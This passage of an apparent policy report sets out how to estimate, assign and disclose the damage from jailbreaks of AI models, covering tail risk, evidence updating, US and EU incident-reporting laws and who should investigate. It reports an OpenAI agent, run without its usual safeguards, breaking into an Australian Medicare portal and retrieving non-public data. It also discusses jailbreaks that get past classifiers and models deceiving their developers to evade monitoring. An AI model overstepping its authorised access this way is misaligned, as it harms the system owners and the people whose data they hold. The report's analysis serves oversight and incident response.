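These calculations assume that every attack does the same amount of damage. When a few possible attacks would be catastrophic, multiplying by the average damage per attack can give an estimate far from nearly every real outcome.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk of an individual or very small group starting an epidemic. In one scenario, future AI systems help many more science graduates to make a virus and plan an attack, and nobody adds new protections. The estimated chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. But in about 99 years out of 100 nobody would die this way, and in the other year the toll might be around 2.5 million. These figures don't multiply exactly, presumably because Righetti combined whole ranges in a simulation.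 An official who read only "14,000 deaths a year" might wrongly prepare for a steady problem like road accidents.

The average is also very sensitive to the worst outcomes. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply that an epidemic kills between 1 million and 4.5 million people on average. If epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded, those averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the average therefore depends on events so rare that there is little evidence about them.

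Past incidents are a poor guide to such events, partly because attackers have different motives. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides attackers into those who want money and those who want disruption. Thieves have little reason to destroy the financial system they steal from, so most recorded losses are limited. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disruptive attack that costs 1,000 units, and otherwise losses average 2 units and never exceed 10. The overall average is about 12 units, but the average of the worst 1% of outcomes is 1,000 units. That second figure depends only on the disruptive attack, so studying more thefts would not help an assessor estimate it.

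A damage assessment should therefore describe the catastrophic case separately. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes expected loss from "stressed" loss, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. The scenario doesn't need a probability, but the assessor has to state its assumptions. *R-BED* would allow a figure for the average of the worst outcomes only if it is based on a defensible distribution of losses. Assessors will rarely have such a distribution after a jailbreak, so a written scenario is more honest. For example, they might describe a state group that obtained help attacking a certain type of power-grid controller, and then list which grids use that controller and how long repairs would take.

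### Revising the estimate

New evidence usually affects some parts of an estimate and not others. Srivastava proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on, when it expires and what would invalidate it. When something changes, the assessor can leave each piece alone, review it, retest it or discard it. A claim that loses its evidence becomes "unresolved", which does not mean safe. Nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions, but the record-keeping is easy to adapt. If ten of the 58 accounts turn out to belong to safety testers, the assessor needs to recalculate the number of users and the share with serious intent, but not the uplift. If a variant of the jailbreak still works, the exposure window reopens and every count of users is out of date.

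The assessor can also update each estimate's weight. Suppose the low estimate starts with a 30% chance of being right, the central one 50% and the high one 20%. The weighted average is 1.38 extra attacks, and the high estimate contributes 87% of it. Investigators then check with likely victims and find no successful attack by any of the jailbreak's users.

How much this should change the weights depends on how many attacks the check would have found. Assume that serious users had a 5% chance of success without the jailbreak. On the high estimate they would then have carried out about 9 successful attacks in total, compared with 0.8 on the central estimate and 0.4 on the low one. Treating the attacks as independent gives these results:

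| Estimate | Starting weight | After a check that finds 10% of attacks | After a check that finds 50% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 35% | 42% |
| Central | 50% | 56% | 58% |
| High | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Average extra attacks | 1.38 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

A thorough check almost rules out the high estimate, while a weak one only halves its weight. Even a careful check is weak in the first weeks after a jailbreak, because most of the attacks may not have happened yet. The assessor should repeat the check after a few months and raise the detection rate only as far as the time elapsed and the victims' records justify.

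## Who should carry out the assessment, and who must be told?

No single organisation holds all the evidence needed for the estimate. Each organisation that holds part of it has reasons to prefer a high or a low figure, and as of December 2026 the law did little to make them share it.

### What each party knows and wants

| Party | What it has | What it lacks | Which figure suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
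| Developer | The logs, the model and the old safeguards | Events on victims' computers; often the attacker's identity | Low, to protect its reputation and keep the model on sale |
| Government | Intelligence on attackers | The logs and the affected version of the model | High if it has already acted; low if its own testers approved the safeguards |
| Victim | Records of the intrusion and of what was taken | Any sign of which model helped | High when it seeks compensation; low when customers may blame it |
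| Rival developer | The same attacker's use of its own model | The first developer's logs | High if only a competitor is affected; low if the technique works on its model too |

Hugging Face could describe the July intrusion in detail but did not know whose agents were responsible. The thief who took Mexican government data used both Claude and GPT-4.1, so neither developer could have reconstructed the whole operation from its own logs.

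The US government had conflicting interests in the Fable 5 case. The Commerce Department had forced the model offline, and a finding of high severity would have justified that. But by the time the model returned, the department's testing centre, CAISI, had endorsed the model's safeguards. If attackers exploited a later jailbreak of Fable 5, a high damage figure would embarrass CAISI as well as Anthropic.

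A developer's damage estimate can be correct even if the developer benefits from a low figure. Anthropic supported its low reading of the Amazon report with tests that anyone with the report could repeat. The conflict of interest is still a reason to check the developer's evidence, particularly its choice of which logs to search.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act copies its main definitions but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, explains how. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a company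 that follows the code complies with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | A "critical safety incident" of one of four kinds | The same four kinds | A "serious incident", including serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that one has occurred | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
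| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Does an exploited jailbreak with no proven injury count? | Almost never | Almost never | Yes, if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach; otherwise probably not |

The four kinds of critical safety incident appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation:

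- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its parameters), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

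A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

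Suppose an attacker uses a jailbreak to get expert-level help with a biological weapon but has not yet built it. The first three kinds don't apply, because the weights are untouched and no harm has occurred. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a jailbreak the user usually does the deceiving. A lawyer might argue that the fourth kind covers a model that disguises its answers at the user's request to get them past a classifier, but that would stretch the wording. So the developer would probably have no duty to report.

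SB 53 also requires a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A developer that found the weapon conversation might still have no duty under this law to warn anyone, even if the attacker seemed close to acting, because the conversation might not qualify as a critical safety incident.

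The law is also hard to apply to hacking. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and the operators in the 2025 espionage campaign had to check Claude's results. A jailbreak that helped a closely involved human hacker could therefore fall outside the law's definition, even if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

SB 53 sets its own baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer could rely on this exclusion if a textbook gave the same help, but not if the only alternative was another foundation model. Anthropic's argument that weaker models found the same flaws would not fit the exclusion, although it is relevant to uplift.

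New York's law would lead to the same answers, but its reporting deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by delaying its conclusion. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

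The EU code would cover more jailbreaks because its five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, that a model directly or indirectly led to. Reasonable suspicion of the model's involvement is enough, and nobody has to be hurt. However, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident prevails if the code conflicts with it. That definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer might argue that a break-in with none of these results doesn't qualify. The unbuilt weapon would be at most a "near miss", which the code mentions only as something to include in a report on a related serious incident.

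The code comes closest to requiring a damage assessment. The initial report must give the dates, the harm, the victims and the chain of events. Updates are due at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must include a root cause analysis that covers the inputs used and any bypass of the safeguards. The code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is unclear whether this will hold in practice.

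None of these reporting rules requires the developer to tell the victim or a rival developer. California and New York let officials share reports with other parts of government, but a hospital whose network the attacker had studied would find out only if someone chose to warn it.

California said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet its high threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The recommendations the state published on 18 November, which are not yet law, include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent oversight and emergency shutdown powers. They are summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading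 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was not a jailbreak. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The case is still good evidence about notification, because the Australian parliament has since received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline:

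| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date, after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
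| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have learned of it | 92 |

Reporting deadlines would have shortened only part of this delay. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August, a five-day deadline on 17 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI sent its email at least two weeks after the latest of these dates. But up to 54 days had passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and a deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that period. If an outsider had jailbroken a model whose developer kept unflagged conversations for 30 days, the developer would have deleted them by the time it recorded the incident.

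The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep. New York's law requires each large developer to register three people officials can contact. Developers need similar contacts inside governments and major infrastructure companies. They should also state in the first line of a warning that somebody has already exploited the flaw.

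In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was similarly careful when he revealed the breach, saying that no personal information was "believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The agency could compare OpenAI's account with its own server records, but the late warning gave it 83 fewer days to preserve them. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

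### Four ways to organise the assessment

Self-assessment by the developer is fastest because its staff already have the records and know the model. It is also the easiest to slant, even without dishonesty. For example, a team that searches only for the jailbreak's reported wording will find few users and can truthfully report that number. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so it offers little protection against a sincere underestimate.

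CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) run a standing process. The agencies would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce and grade them, share the results across the government and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. This would combine technical testing with intelligence on attackers, and officials would not have to improvise as they did over Fable 5. However, the proposal mainly addresses how severe a jailbreak is and includes no step for searching a developer's logs or checking victims' records, so it would not produce a damage assessment by itself. The NSA also exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, which could give it a reason to keep some findings secret.

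When the government lifted the export controls in June, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns quickly and notify "appropriate government counterparts". It also promised to let officials test new safeguards, show them its threat reports before publication, and take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. These promises go further than SB 53 in that they don't depend on injury or a billion dollars of damage. But they set no deadline, don't mention sharing logs, and let Anthropic decide what is significant. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor, so it might never have notified the government of a finding like Amazon's. The promises also cover only the US government, although the victims could be anywhere.

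Independent investigators have less reason to favour a particular answer, but they depend on whoever controls the evidence. Katie Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her to appraise the Amazon report (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report. METR's investigators also depended on OpenAI to search its own systems. The EU code defines an independent outsider as someone who has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches conclusions free from its control. An investigator could meet that definition and still see only the records the company had selected.

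California is trying to create a supply of independent assessors. It recently passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither guarantees that there will be enough qualified people. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that companies hold much of the expertise and that government should verify their claims. Before the report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. Such moves are legitimate, but they show how hard it will be to find experts with no ties to the companies.

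It is probably best to divide the work by time. The developer should preserve the records, warn likely victims and write the first version, because nobody else can do this within days. An outside team should take over if the developer confirms use against a real target or cannot read a large share of the traffic. That team needs the right to draw its own random samples, which is how METR exposed the gaps in OpenAI's first selection. Government analysts can add their judgement of who the attackers were, in a classified annex if necessary. An outside review of the finished reasoning, like the one in 1999, would be a useful extra check but cannot replace access to the logs.

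### What to publish

The public will learn very little from the reports the law requires. California exempts them from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions shared with legislators may have passages removed to protect trade secrets. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised, aggregated information, and New York's first summary is due in 2028. An outside expert could not use a count of incidents to check a damage estimate.

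Some secrecy is justified. Publishing the exact wording of a jailbreak helps others repeat it, and even after one model is patched, a variant may work on other models. Publishing which accounts investigators have found lets the attacker work out which ones they have missed. Early publication can also hamper the victim's response. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready.

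But secrecy also makes weak assessments harder to challenge. During the Fable 5 dispute, outsiders had to choose between two confident accounts of a report that almost none of them had read. Keeping a technique secret also does not stop attackers who already have it, and potential victims who do not know about it cannot look for intruders.

Giving different readers different details resolves most of this conflict. Other developers need the technique so they can test their own models. Likely victims need server addresses, samples of malicious code and a description of the systems under threat, but not the prompts. The public version can give the exposure window, the number of accounts, the share of traffic that investigators could read, the tools they used as the baseline, and the tier of each claim. These details would let outside experts challenge the estimate without helping anyone repeat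 the jailbreak.

A description of the affected systems warns their owners, but it also suggests targets to attackers who have the model's answers and have not thought of using them that way. If the owners can repair the flaw quickly, it makes sense to warn them privately a short time before publishing. If the flaw will take years to remove, as in some industrial equipment, the assessor may have to restrict the description and publish only that it exists.
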